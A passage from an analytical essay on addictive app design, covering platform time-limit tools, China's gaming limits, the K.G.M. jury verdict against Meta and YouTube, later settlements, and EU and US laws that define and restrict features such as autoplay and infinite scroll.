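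TikTok's minute and a half is hard to compare with the hour that Danish teenagers gave up. The Danish teenagers had agreed to install the app, and it interrupted them at every or nearly every opening, whereas TikTok's average includes every teenager who never wanted a limit and dismissed it at once. A fairer test would offer a firm limit to teenagers who asked for one. According to an internal TikTok document, minors lack the "executive function to control their screen time", which is a reason to make their limit harder to dismiss.

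Meta's main response has been Teen Accounts, which Instagram launched in 2024. They restrict contact from strangers and exposure to sensitive content, add time reminders, and let parents supervise more closely. The Danish authority points out that most such measures limit what teenagers can see or do and don't aim to reduce how much they use the app. In preliminary findings against Meta, the European Commission cited an audit by researchers at New York University and Northeastern University. The researchers found that 66% of Instagram's youth safety tools either didn't work or were too hard for young people to find, according to NYU Tandon's *Facebook and Instagram's 'Addictive Design' May Violate European Law, EU Commission Finds*.

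Meta had rejected a similar audit in September 2025. It said that the auditors had misstated how its tools work, and that teenagers with the new protections saw less sensitive content and spent less time on Instagram at night. Both sides could be partly right, since a default that mutes notifications overnight may work well while a dozen optional tools go unused. An audit also can't establish that a working tool makes a difference. TikTok's prompt would presumably have passed an audit, because it appeared when it was supposed to.

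### China's playing limits

China has gone furthest in limiting play by law. From November 2019, people under 18 could play online games for only 90 minutes a day, or three hours on public holidays, and not at all between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. Since September 2021, they have been allowed to play only from 8 to 9 p.m. on Fridays, Saturdays, Sundays and public holidays. Companies must check players' ages against their identity documents and log minors out when their time is up.

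*No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming* (Zendle, Flick and colleagues, 2023) looked for an effect of China's 2019 playtime rules in seven billion hours of play recorded by Unity, a widely used game-making tool. It defined heavy play as more than four hours a day on six days a week. The share of accounts that played heavily was 0.77% in the eleven weeks before the rules and 0.88% in the weeks after. Many other countries saw similar or larger increases over the same period, so the rules probably didn't backfire. The share also rose after the 2021 rules, from 0.44% to 0.59%.

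The researchers think the most plausible explanation is that the policy was ineffective. They acknowledge that their data don't include ages, but this seems a more serious problem than they allow. Tencent, China's largest games company, reported that minors accounted for only 6.4% of play time on its games in 2020. If minors made up the same share of the Unity accounts and were as likely as adults to play heavily, stopping all of them from doing so would have reduced the overall share of heavy players from 0.77% to about 0.72%. The ordinary rise among adults would have hidden that drop. The researchers had decided beforehand that only a doubling or halving of the odds of heavy play would matter, and no rule for minors could have halved them. Unity's data also come mainly from small studios, which may have ignored rules that Tencent says it followed.

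Wang's *Restricting Video Games in China*, which had data on people's ages, found a large effect. It used national surveys to compare high-school students aged 16 or 17, whom the 2021 rules covered, with those aged 18 or 19, before and after the change. Minors' internet use fell by 56 minutes a day relative to the older students'. The minors' studying, grades and health didn't measurably improve, and their reported well-being fell slightly. Each survey included fewer than a thousand people aged 16 to 19, so the study could have missed small gains.

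Evasion of the limits was also common. Wang cites reports that about a third of minors used a parent's account. Wang also cites industry figures in which the share of minors playing less than three hours a week, or not at all, rose only from 68% to 75%. The law allowed about three hours in an ordinary week, so roughly a quarter were probably still exceeding it.

The two studies are more compatible than their titles suggest. The rules seem to have cut minors' time online considerably, though far from completely, and the freed hour didn't lead to more homework or better health. A teenager who played as much as the forty-hour player would have lost most of a hobby he was happy with. The rules wouldn't help a loot-box buyer of the same age, who could spend his savings well within the allowed hour.

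### Who and what the trials leave out

Few of these experiments include children. The autoplay trial enrolled only adults. The main exception is the Danish trial, which enrolled participants as young as 13 but tested prompts without altering the feed. Schaffner and colleagues cite an earlier study by Alexis Hiniker and colleagues, which found that autoplay weakened young children's self-regulation and led parents to step in more often. Companies routinely test features on teenagers, but the public learned of TikTok's result only because a lawyer failed to redact a document properly.

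These studies also include few people with the most serious problems. If 1% of viewers had lost control of their viewing, a group of 38 would probably include none of them. People who volunteer for a study of screen time have usually noticed a problem and want to do something about it, whereas someone who has stopped going to work may never see the advertisement. The Danish results for people who scored high on an addiction scale are encouraging, but a high score is not enough to diagnose addiction.

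Finally, nearly all the trials change one feature at a time, and features can stand in for each other. Suppose people use an app for an hour a day when it has both autoplay and an endless feed, and that the effects of removing them are as follows:

| Minutes a day | Endless feed | Feed with an end |
|---|---|---|
| Autoplay on | 60 | 55 |
| Autoplay off | 55 | 35 |

If two features can each keep people using an app, removing either one alone might save five minutes, while removing both saves twenty-five. Separate trials would suggest that removing both saves only ten. If the features work only in combination, removing either one gives the full saving, and adding the results of separate trials overstates the effect of removing both. To measure how features interact, researchers would have to test every combination, and an app with four such features has sixteen. A platform with a hundred million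 users could test all sixteen at once, but dividing Schaffner's 76 volunteers among them would have put about five people in each group.

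## American juries and the question of defective design

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found against Meta and YouTube in the first American social media addiction case to reach a jury. A company can test combinations of features on millions of users, but a jury in such a case hears about one person who used one combination, and has to decide whether it harmed her.

### Suing over the scroll

Section 230 of the 1996 Communications Decency Act generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. If a stranger's video teaches a girl to starve herself, she can sue the stranger but usually not the company whose app showed it to her. Her lawyers may argue instead that the company built an app she couldn't stop using, and that she would have lost sleep whatever the videos were about. The lawyers in the Los Angeles case took this approach to get past Section 230, according to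 Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026).

Such a claim can take three legal forms. In negligence, the plaintiff says the company harmed her by not taking reasonable care. In failure to warn, she says it should have told users about a danger they wouldn't recognise. Product liability is stricter, because a maker can be liable for a defective product even if it was careful. The product liability claims never reached the Los Angeles jury, because the court held that social media platforms are not products, as SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* explains. The verdict was therefore about carelessness, although people often describe it as a ruling on defective products.

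In a November 2025 order, Judge Carolyn Kuhl let the other two claims go to trial (Los Angeles Superior Court, 2025). Meta had argued that infinite scroll merely led the plaintiff to other people's content. Kuhl answered that a feature can be a cause of harm even if it works by keeping someone watching harmful posts. She also rejected the idea that Section 230 applies whenever a claim couldn't exist without somebody else's content. Almost nothing on Instagram would interest anyone without other people's posts, so that reading would protect nearly every feature.

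Meta also relied on the First Amendment's protection of free speech. In Moody v. NetChoice (2024), the US Supreme Court compared a platform that selects and arranges posts to an editor. Kuhl held that endless scrolling is different because it affects how people use the app regardless of which posts they see.

This distinction works better for infinite scroll and autoplay than for ranking, because a recommender system chooses posts, which is much closer to an editor's job. But the Supreme Court said in Moody that it wasn't ruling on feeds whose algorithms respond only to users' behaviour, and ranking videos by predicted watch time looks a lot like that.

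### The case of K.G.M.

The plaintiff, whom court papers call K.G.M., was 20 at the time of the trial. She said she had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. Before the trial, she testified that social media had contributed to her anxiety and depression and made her more insecure, and that autoplay had contributed to her addiction. Her case also targeted infinite scroll and algorithmic recommendations, according to the R Street Institute's *What K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms Means for Liability and Free Speech*. She had also sued Snapchat and TikTok, which settled before the trial.

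She had to show both that the features can cause such harm in general and that they had harmed her. For the first, her lawyers relied partly on the psychiatrist Kara Bagot, whose report describes how autoplay makes a platform addictive. The companies tried to exclude Bagot's testimony, but Kuhl allowed it. They also argued that science has not shown social media to be a cause of poor mental health, and researchers still dispute whether heavy use is an addiction.

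Adam Mosseri, who runs Instagram, told the jury that clinical addiction is different from "problematic use". When K.G.M.'s lawyer asked about a day when she spent 16 hours on Instagram, Mosseri said it sounded like problematic use. Clinicians draw a similar distinction, but it didn't help Meta much because a negligence claim requires carelessness and harm, not a diagnosis of addiction.

The companies had better arguments about K.G.M. herself. The law professor Goldman (2026) writes in *Comments on the Jury Verdict* that her life was "full of trauma", and the companies blamed her troubles on that. He adds that some evidence suggested social media had helped her cope. According to Latest News Todays' *Jury finds Meta and YouTube negligent in landmark lawsuit*, YouTube's lawyer pointed out that her medical records contained no mention of addiction to YouTube. YouTube also said she had averaged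 only about a minute a day on Shorts, its endless feed of short videos.

The trauma evidence could support either side. A child's unhappiness may explain why she uses Instagram a lot, but it may also make the app harder for her to put down, and the law doesn't generally excuse a careless defendant because the victim was easy to hurt. K.G.M.'s lawyers showed jurors an internal Meta study, Project Myst, in which teenagers with more difficult life experiences were less able to moderate their social media use, and parental supervision made little difference. Another internal document argued that Meta had to bring in "tweens" to win over teenagers, although Instagram's minimum age is 13. Such documents are evidence of what Meta knew and wanted, but they can't establish how Instagram affected K.G.M.

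### Seven questions

The Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) for Meta asked the jury seven questions:

1. Was Meta negligent in the design or operation of Instagram?
2. Was that negligence a substantial factor in causing harm to K.G.M.?
3. Did Meta know, or should it have known, that Instagram was likely to be dangerous when a minor used it in a foreseeable way?
4. Did Meta know, or should it have known, that users wouldn't realise the danger?
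5. Did Meta fail to warn of the danger adequately?
6. Would a reasonable company have given a warning or instructions?
7. Was the lack of a warning a substantial factor in causing harm to K.G.M.?

The jury answered yes to all seven questions, and to the same questions about YouTube. It deliberated for nearly 44 hours over nine days, and at one point told Kuhl it was struggling to agree about one of the defendants. The verdict wasn't unanimous, but California requires only nine of twelve jurors to agree in a civil case.

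The jury put K.G.M.'s losses at $3 million and assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube. On a separate *Verdict Form*, which required stronger evidence, it found that both companies had acted with "malice, oppression, or fraud". That finding allowed it to add punitive damages of $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube, according to the Daily Journal's *Punitive damages awarded after Meta, YouTube negligence verdict* (2026). If the verdict stands, Meta owes $4.2 million, about what it takes in from advertising every nine minutes, and YouTube owes $1.8 million.

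The finding on warnings is probably the weakest part of the verdict. Both companies argued that no warning would have changed what K.G.M. did, according to Product Law Perspective (2026). She hadn't read Instagram's terms of service, and a message asking people to reflect had no effect in the one sec experiment. The better evidence concerned her mother, who learned of the dangers from a television programme years later and testified that she would never have given her daughter a phone had she known. A warning could plausibly work on a parent who is still deciding whether to buy a phone. But once her daughter has been ill, a mother can easily say she would have refused the phone, and other parents have bought phones despite plenty of alarming news coverage.

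On 9 June Kuhl refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. According to Insurance Journal (2026), she found "substantial evidence" that Instagram's design had harmed K.G.M. regardless of content, and noted that the court had repeatedly told jurors not to consider content. The Social Media Victims Law Center's *Court Denies Meta and Google’s Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026), a statement from K.G.M.'s side, quotes her as finding evidence that YouTube had put profits above minors' safety. Both companies said they would appeal.

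### The verdict of the day before

On 24 March, a jury in Santa Fe, New Mexico, ordered Meta to pay $375 million. This verdict had a different legal basis from the other, though commentators often treat the two as a pair. The state sued under its consumer protection law over sexual exploitation of children on Facebook and Instagram and misleading statements about safety, and the jury found that Meta had broken that law. The money was a civil penalty, not compensation for a particular user's illness. Meta said it would appeal.

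Peter Chapman of the Knight-Georgetown Institute, which welcomed both verdicts, said that juries had for the first time found that platforms' design choices were "a substantial factor" in concrete harm. That describes the Los Angeles verdict well. The New Mexico verdict is much weaker evidence about whether a feed is addictive, because a company can mislead parents about predators on an app that isn't addictive.

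### Videos of paint drying

In *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026), Mike Masnick, who edits the technology site Techdirt, imagines an Instagram on which every post is a video of paint drying. He argues that nobody would be addicted or harmed, even though the app would still have infinite scroll, autoplay and notifications. He concludes that these features matter only because of the content they deliver, so a claim about design is really a claim about content. Goldman also calls the line between design and publishing decisions "illusory", because a social media service consists of other people's posts and its design is a way of presenting them.

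The thought experiment shows that a feed needs interesting content to do harm, but the design may still contribute to that harm, just as faulty brakes can cause a crash only when the car is moving. To measure what a feature contributes, researchers have to change it while keeping the content the same. Schaffner and colleagues did this by turning off autoplay on Netflix. Participants without autoplay watched less than the control group, even though both had the same programmes available, so the difference was an effect of the design.

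In Scientific American's *What the Meta and Google verdict means for your social media feed*, a supporter of the design theory compares social media to a slot machine that tracks a player's favourite games, buzzes when friends start playing and spins again by itself. He argues that Section 230 exists mainly to spare companies the burden of policing what users post. A company can stop autoplay without checking any posts, so a claim about autoplay hardly adds to that burden.

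I think this reply succeeds for some injuries and struggles with others.

Someone who scrolls until 2 a.m. loses sleep whether she is watching cooking videos or diet videos. But K.G.M. also said that social media had made her insecure, and her insecurity presumably depended on what she saw. Jurors who had to ignore content could hardly work out how much of it came from the scrolling alone.

Masnick also worries about others who run websites. Even a small forum has to put its posts in some order, such as newest first, and he expects lawyers to call that a design choice too. Meta can afford a trial lasting weeks, but a volunteer who runs a beekeeping forum can't afford even to get a weak case dismissed. Goldman adds that changes to a platform affect everyone who uses it, including communities that benefit from it and had no voice in the trial. These are good reasons for courts to limit the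 theory, perhaps to features that a company tested and kept because they prolonged use, but weaker reasons to protect every feature.

### What twelve people can settle

The seven questions don't contain the word "addictive". Jurors could answer yes to all of them while disagreeing about whether K.G.M. was addicted or just kept up too late too often. The form also asked about "design or operation" as a whole, so an engineer who wanted to comply with the verdict couldn't tell from the answers whether the jury blamed infinite scroll, autoplay, the recommendations or some combination.

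A "substantial factor" needn't be the main cause. Jurors could believe that trauma caused most of the harm and still find Meta liable if they thought Instagram had made a real contribution. That is a reasonable rule for compensating one person, but a verdict under it can't establish how many other users the app harms, or whether it harms the average user.

The law also requires an injury, which leaves out most of the four users. The forty-hour player and the streak keeper haven't suffered one. The late-night watcher has lost sleep, but she knows the feed doesn't end, so she would have trouble claiming that nobody warned her. The loot-box buyer has lost his rent, but negligence law seldom compensates people for purely financial losses, and he would probably have a better claim under consumer protection law. A company can therefore ignore what users want, or manipulate them, without giving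 any of them much of a case.

K.G.M.'s case was a bellwether, a case that a court tries early to help both sides estimate what thousands of similar claims are worth. Goldman calls the result "just one datapoint", because later plaintiffs will have different histories and both sides will improve their arguments. The result still gives companies a strong reason to change. At $6 million each, 2,400 cases would cost $14.4 billion, though other juries might award much less or nothing.

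### Settlements since August

About 2,400 such lawsuits are pending in federal court, according to The Next Web's *The Ninth Circuit let 2,400 addiction lawsuits proceed without touching Section 230*. The plaintiffs include school districts, municipalities and individuals. The companies asked the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, to stop the cases under Section 230. On 10 August it ruled that it had no jurisdiction to hear the appeal yet. The companies must wait until the district court has finished, according to EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can’t Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses* (2026). The appeals court has therefore not ruled on the design theory.

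That cleared the way for a trial in Oakland, California, later in August. A group of states accused Meta of designing features to addict children, hiding this from the public, and collecting data on children under 13 without their parents' consent. Mosseri had begun to testify, and the states expected to call Mark Zuckerberg, when Meta settled on 26 August. It agreed to pay $17 billion to resolve the claims of 47 states, according to *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026). *Meta agrees to settle social media addiction case for up to $16.8B* (Clausen and Fernandez, 2026) gives the figure in court records as up to $16.8 billion.

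Unlike the Los Angeles verdict, the settlement specifies features. Meta agreed to a "hard cap" on children's daily time, pauses during use, no push notifications during school hours on weekdays, limits on "like" counts, and stronger age checks and parental controls. A cap that children can't dismiss could do far more than TikTok's prompt did, but its effect will depend on the age checks, since many Chinese teenagers got around their country's playing limits by using a parent's account. Because the trial stopped early, no jury decided whether the states were right about any of these features.

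The second Los Angeles trial ended even sooner. The plaintiffs were K.D.B., an 18-year-old from Mississippi, and S.J., a 16-year-old, according to *Woman Settles With Meta; She, Second Plaintiff Proceed to Trial vs. Snap* (2026). They said that addictive design had caused their depression, anxiety and eating disorders. CBS News' *Snap reaches settlement in social media addiction lawsuit ahead of trial* (2026) reported that Meta settled with K.D.B. on 30 October, during jury selection, and that Snap, the last remaining defendant, settled with both plaintiffs on 2 November.

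Settlements make the record of verdicts hard to interpret. Companies can settle the cases they most expect to lose and fight the ones they expect to win, so the cases that reach a verdict are not a representative sample. A settlement doesn't prove fault, because a company may settle just to avoid the cost and publicity of a trial.

The first trials in the school districts' lawsuits are due to begin in February 2027. K.G.M.'s case could take longer to resolve. The lawyer Jonathan Cedarbaum expects an appeal to reach the California Supreme Court and thinks the questions about Section 230 and the First Amendment will probably go on to the US Supreme Court, according to Best Law Firms' *Will the Meta-YouTube Verdict Be Big Tech's Big Tobacco Moment?*. A US Supreme Court ruling for the companies could end most of the remaining cases, including strong ones.

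### Lawsuits against game makers

Similar lawsuits against game companies are at a much earlier stage. In one California case, families accuse Epic Games (the maker of Fortnite), Roblox and Microsoft of addicting children. Law360's *Roblox Addiction Judge Wonders 'Where We Are As A Society'* reported that at a hearing in June 2026, the judge was still considering whether to send the dispute to arbitration. There, a private arbitrator decides the case instead of a jury, usually because the customer accepted terms that required it. In September a Florida teenager sued in federal court over Roblox and Fortnite, saying the companies marketed the games as safe and educational but that his gaming addiction had hurt his schoolwork, according to Law360's *Roblox, Fortnite Not Actually Classroom-Safe, Student Says*.

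Section 230 would help most game makers less than it helps Meta, because a studio creates its own levels, timers and loot boxes. (Roblox is an exception, since its users build the games.) But the Supreme Court ruled in 2011 that video games are protected speech, and a game's rules are harder to separate from its content than autoplay is from a video. A studio could argue that a difficult level or a seasonal event is part of the work, much as a cliffhanger is part of a novel. That argument would be less convincing for a hidden system that makes the level easier when a player is about to quit.

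## How legislators and regulators define addictive design

Unlike a jury, which looks back at what happened to one user, a law has to describe the designs it covers in advance, clearly enough for a company to know what to change. Legislators and regulators have tried making companies look for risks and reduce them, forbidding designs that are intended or likely to cause overuse, and naming particular features, such as autoplay. The Joint Research Centre's *Addictive online design* (2026), a review by the European Commission's scientists, describes such design as aimed at "captivating attention and maximising user engagement". That description also largely fits ordinary entertainment, such as quiz shows, so a law needs a narrower definition.

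The European Union is trying all three. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) point out in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that two laws the Commission proposed in autumn 2026 are the first EU legislative texts to use "addictive design" in their operative provisions, the parts that create duties. Neither will bind anyone until the European Parliament and the member states agree on a final text. The law the Commission is already enforcing against TikTok and Meta doesn't define the term.

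### A duty to look for the risk

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) places extra duties on very large platforms, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires them to assess the risks their services create, including serious harm to people's "physical and mental well-being". Article 35 requires them to reduce those risks with "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures. Each company carries out its own assessment, and the European Commission judges whether it was good enough.

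On 6 February 2026 the European Commission announced preliminary findings that TikTok had failed in both duties. Its announcement, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), names four features: infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and a highly personalised recommender system. The Commission argues that constant new content shifts users' brains into "autopilot mode", which may lead to compulsive behaviour. It found that TikTok had disregarded signs of such behaviour, including how long minors used the app at night and how often people opened it. It also found that TikTok's time limits were too easy to dismiss and that its parental controls required too much time and skill from parents. The Commission wants TikTok to phase out features such as infinite scroll, introduce effective screen-time breaks, including at night, and adapt its recommender system.

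The findings against Meta on 10 July were similar. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026), Meta had ignored information about minors' use at night and had not considered how optimising reels and stories could lead to compulsive use. The Commission went further on the remedy this time, asking for autoplay and infinite scroll to be off by default and for a "less engagement-oriented" recommender system.

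Stokel-Walker reported that TikTok called the February findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to challenge them by every available means. A final decision against a company can bring a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, reportedly hoped for sales of $186 billion in 2025, so the maximum would be about $11 billion. Meta can inspect the Commission's file and reply in writing. It argued in 2025 that teenagers with its newer protections spent less time on Instagram at night. If the Commission accepts those figures, Meta would have answered part of the case.

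Slaughter and May, a law firm, objects that the DSA neither prohibits addictive design nor defines it. The firm doubts that the Commission can lawfully force a company to redesign its product on such a vague basis, particularly when a law written to address addictive design was due within months. The firm is right that the DSA's binding articles neither prohibit nor define it. The Act comes closest in a recital that mentions interface design that "may stimulate behavioural addictions". Recitals are introductory passages that help courts interpret a law but create no duties.

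A law can impose a safety duty without listing every hazard. An employer, for example, must protect workers from a dangerous machine even if no statute mentions it. The EU's Digital Services Act has already worked this way once. In 2024 TikTok agreed to withdraw from the EU a programme that gave users points for tasks such as watching videos, after the Commission objected that the company had launched it without assessing the risks.

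The vagueness is a more serious problem for the remedy. Article 35 requires effective measures but doesn't specify what they must affect or by how much. The Commission complains that Meta's time tools don't lead to a "meaningful reduction" in use. A better target would be how often people exceed limits they set for themselves, which Meta could measure and which wouldn't affect contented users.

Platforms already mix survey results and measures of quality into their rankings, and their own staff have found that this can raise retention. Slaughter and May therefore overstates the conflict when it regards making a feed "less engagement-oriented" as a challenge to the whole purpose of a recommender system. But Meta would still have to guess how much less engagement-oriented its feed must be.

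The duty is most useful for making companies investigate. Nobody has validated night use as a marker of compulsive use, so TikTok's night-time figures aren't proof by themselves that anyone has a problem. The Commission, however, faults TikTok for ignoring them. A company that holds the logs can reasonably be expected to follow up a weak warning sign, especially when outsiders can't.

In November 2026 the Commission made a separate finding about TikTok's "rabbit hole" effect. Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' For You feed* (2026) reports that the concern is exposure of children and vulnerable users to harmful content, and that TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate". This problem differs from addictive design. For example, a girl might linger on one video about extreme dieting and then get dozens more. TikTok could fix that by varying what it shows her, but the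 feed might be just as hard to leave. It could also give the feed an end and still fill it with diet videos.

Article 34 isn't limited to minors, so the duty also covers the late-night watcher, who is an adult. It does little for the other three users, since most games and language apps are not very large platforms. Smaller platforms have a lighter duty under Article 28 to keep minors safe. The Commission's non-binding guidelines on that article suggest that platforms turn off, by default, features that can contribute to excessive use.

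### Intended or likely to cause overuse

The proposed EU KIDS Act, which the Commission presented on 17 September 2026, would turn some of those guidelines into firm rules. Galissaire (2026), in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?*, explains that under Article 9, social media and video-sharing platforms must not be designed or operated in ways "intended or likely to encourage compulsive or excessive use by minors". The article also lists examples:

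- autoplay and endless feeds without meaningful breaks;
- notifications designed to pull minors back;
- rewards for posting or livestreaming;
- mechanisms that pressure users to return regularly or lose benefits.

Under the phrase "intended or likely", a company could break the rule in two ways. It would break it by adding a streak to hook teenagers, even if they ignored the streak. It would also break it by adding a feature without that intention if its tests then showed that teenagers couldn't stop using it. Regulators would look for intention in internal documents and for likely effects in experiments.

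"Likely" is hard to apply when a design has a small effect on a large number of people. Suppose autoplay raises the share of teenagers who use an app compulsively from 2% to 2.5%. Autoplay is unlikely to make any one teenager a compulsive user, but among a million teenagers it would produce about 5,000 more compulsive users. A regulator who cares about public health would presumably count that increase, but a company could argue that an effect on one teenager in 200 isn't what "likely" means.

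"Excessive" use is even harder to judge than compulsive use, because regulators can judge compulsion partly by the user's own intentions, whereas someone has to decide how much use is too much. If the forty-hour player were sixteen and spent those hours happily watching videos of other people's games, a regulator could call the amount excessive without finding anything wrong with his life. Dropping the word, or tying it to harm, would remove that problem.

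Commission President Ursula von der Leyen says the proposal reverses the burden of proof, so that "it is for platforms to show they are safe by design". LaCasse reports in *European Commission unveils EU KIDS Act* that companies would have to submit compliance plans and present new products to an independent auditor. The Commission would aim to finish investigations within 90 days, and fines could again reach 6% of turnover.

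This reversal has some statistical support. Even with a perfect test for compulsive use, researchers would need about 14,000 teenagers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that rise from 2% to 2.5%. TikTok could easily run a trial that large, while a university would struggle. But there is no perfect test, and no trial can show that the effect is exactly zero. The Commission would therefore have to decide how large an effect it would tolerate, or no company could meet the burden of proof.

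The list of features avoids some of these arguments, because an official can see whether an app has autoplay without measuring anybody's compulsion. Other entries need judgement. "Meaningful breaks", for example, could mean a message that a teenager swipes away or a feed that stops for ten minutes. The Commission's complaints about TikTok's tools suggest that it wouldn't accept a message like TikTok's time-limit prompt, which barely reduced teenagers' use.

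A list can also cover too much or too little. The last entry describes a streak almost perfectly, so it would ban one that a sixteen-year-old had chosen to use on a video platform to make herself practise the guitar. Article 9 would not cover an identical streak in a language app, because a language app is neither social media nor a video-sharing platform.

Online games do fall under other parts of the proposal. AFJV's *EU Kids Act* (2026) argues that the most important change for the games industry is the extension of child-protection rules to game design, including "mécanismes d'engagement" (engagement mechanisms), rather than the age limit for social media. But Steininger's *EU Kids Act* (2026) suggests that the effect on games may be limited because the draft names the PEGI age ratings as a benchmark. Steininger's *Game and USK Warn Against Weakening of Youth Protection* (2026) reports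 that Germany's games association and its ratings body fear the law could even weaken existing protection.

### What a minor's feed could learn from

Article 10 would change how companies rank feeds for anyone under 18. PPC Land's *EU KIDS Act sets 6-month deadline to disable existing under-15 accounts* (2026) explains that recommender systems would have to give "primary weight" to users' stated preferences. Recommendations based on implicit signals, such as how long a minor watched a video, would be off by default. Companies would also have to evaluate their recommendations by quality, safety and effects on mental health.

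The rule on implicit signals would exclude watch time, which Kuaishou's engineers treat as their most important metric. A fifteen-year-old who tells the app that she likes football and baking would see videos about them, even if she always stops to watch street fights. But few people use the controls that platforms already offer, so the rule's effect might depend largely on the questions an app asks when she signs up.

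The requirement to evaluate effects on mental health could matter more. A company that had to measure how teenagers slept, as well as how long they watched, would at least find out if a feature was keeping them up late.

The proposal is best known for its age limit. Under Article 6, children under 15 could not open their own account on a service that has any one of five features. These include recommendations based on profiling and interfaces that allow uninterrupted consumption or prompt users to return. Parents could set up a restricted account for a 13- or 14-year-old, with a limit of an hour a day. According to Dreyer's *Der geplante EU KIDS Act*, every large platform today has at least one of the five features. A company could in principle admit younger users by removing all five, but this is probably a weak incentive to do so.

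Article 6 has no exemption for small services, so a social network for young beekeepers would fall under it if members could write to strangers. Dreyer notes that the law does not cover messaging services, although much of the risk of unwanted contact arises there. The age limit applies to accounts, so it wouldn't stop a twelve-year-old from watching YouTube without one.

Dreyer also explains why the Commission concentrated on design. Member states have traditionally judged whether content suits children, as part of their cultural policy. Rules on notifications or autoplay apply whatever the videos show, so the Commission can base them on its power to regulate the single market. Lawyers in the American cases also separated design from content, to get around Section 230. In both places, the distinction owes a good deal to who has legal power over what, although design and content both affect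 a child who can't stop watching.

Critics have concentrated on age checks. The design rules would apply to every user unless the company had established that she was over 18. An adult like the late-night watcher would therefore get the protected version by default. She might like it, but she would have to identify herself and prove her age to turn it off. *EU Kids Act Won't Keep the Internet Accountable and Trustworthy* (2026), from the American digital rights group EFF, warns that the law would put services behind age gates and undermine everyone's privacy. CCIA, which lobbies for technology companies, warns that a store of identity data linking children to their parents would attract criminals. Caddock's *The EU KIDS Act* (2026) adds that companies whose services aren't aimed at children could also face new duties.

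These objections apply more to the age checks than to the design rules. The Commission could avoid most of them by applying the same rules to all ages, but that would restrict adults who want autoplay.

### An off switch for everyone

The Digital Fairness Act, the November proposal that would also restrict loot boxes, takes a milder approach to features for all consumers. Article 17 recognises that autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, engagement streaks and some interactions with AI can encourage "compulsive or excessive use", according to Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*. Companies could keep these features but would have to let people turn them off.

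EU law on unfair commercial practices protects consumers' "transactional decisions", such as whether to buy something. Article 3 of the proposal would make clear that continuing to use a service is also such a decision, according to *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026). A company that tricked someone into watching for another hour could then break consumer law even if that person paid nothing. This matters for ad-funded feeds, which earn money from users' time.

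The Commission considered having attention-maximising features turned off by default for everyone. Domínguez de Olazábal, who advises the campaign group European Digital Rights, reports that the Commission rejected this partly out of concern that it would disrupt business models and consumers' experience. The European Parliament had asked for stricter rules for minors, which would ban the most dangerous practices and turn off others by default, including infinite scroll and autoplay.

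The concern about consumers' experience has some basis, since about half of the people who went without autoplay in the Netflix trial planned to turn it back on. But about a third planned to leave it off. Among 1,000 viewers with the same preferences, about 333 would rather not have autoplay. If it starts on and only a tenth of them find the switch, about 33 turn it off and 300 keep a feature they don't want. If it starts off, the 500 who like it have to turn it on once.

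Companies would also have every reason to tell those 500 where the button is, but they have no such reason to advertise an off switch. The default therefore determines who has to make the effort, and under Article 17 it is the people who struggle to stop.

Domínguez de Olazábal fears a repeat of cookie banners, with confusing controls that annoy people until someone proposes weakening the law. But the comparison also counts against her side. Cookie banners exist because websites need people's consent in advance, and a rule that kept autoplay off until users agreed to it would give apps the same reason to keep asking. The draft partly addresses this by banning repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. If that ban is enforced, an off-by-default rule would probably be better for users than one that only requires an off switch.

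She also cites the Commission's consultation, in which 58% of respondents who supported EU action on addictive design wanted such features to be opt-in. That figure doesn't represent the public or all respondents. She is more persuasive when she warns that a company could try to use the off switch as a defence for a feature that might already be unlawful under the draft's general ban on manipulative design. The final text could rule out that defence in a sentence.

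Industry critics think even requiring an off switch for these design features goes too far. The American technology policy think tank ITIF (2026) calls addictive design a "made-up category" and argues that no clinical evidence shows the features cause addiction. It adds that a test based on compulsive or excessive use might also classify books and television as addictive.

ITIF is right that social media addiction has no diagnosis of its own, but Article 17 concerns compulsive or excessive use, which is a lower standard. Someone who watches late at night can want autoplay off without having a diagnosis. Uncertain evidence is also a better argument against banning a feature than against letting users turn it off. If the Commission turns out to be wrong about streaks, people who like them will still be able to use them.

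The consumer group BEUC disagrees with ITIF. Its director, Agustín Reyna, called the proposal a "much-needed tool" for giving consumers control over their time and money (Kitson, 2026, *EU to make addictive app features easier to switch off*).

The switch would help the streak keeper most. She could turn off the counter and stop opening the app, while a learner who finds the counter useful could keep it. The late-night watcher could turn off autoplay during the day, but she might turn it back on at night. It would help her if users could choose to delay any change back until the next day, when changes to the time limits took effect in the *Digital Addiction* experiment. Article 17 would not help the loot-box buyer, but other articles of the proposal cover that case.

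### American states and the personalised feed

New York's Stop Addictive Feeds Exploitation (SAFE) for Kids Act of 2024 defines an "addictive feed" as one that selects or orders users' posts "based, in whole or in part, on information associated with the user" or the user's device. California's SB 976, passed the same year, uses nearly the same words. Neither definition mentions compulsion, excess or harm. Both laws exempt posts from accounts the user has chosen to follow and results the user has searched for. Companies may not give minors an addictive feed unless a parent consents.

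This definition is much easier to apply than "intended or likely", because an engineer can check whether a feed uses a teenager's viewing history without having to decide whether she watches too much. It also fits some of the evidence, since people with chronological feeds spent about a fifth less time on Facebook in the 2020 experiment.

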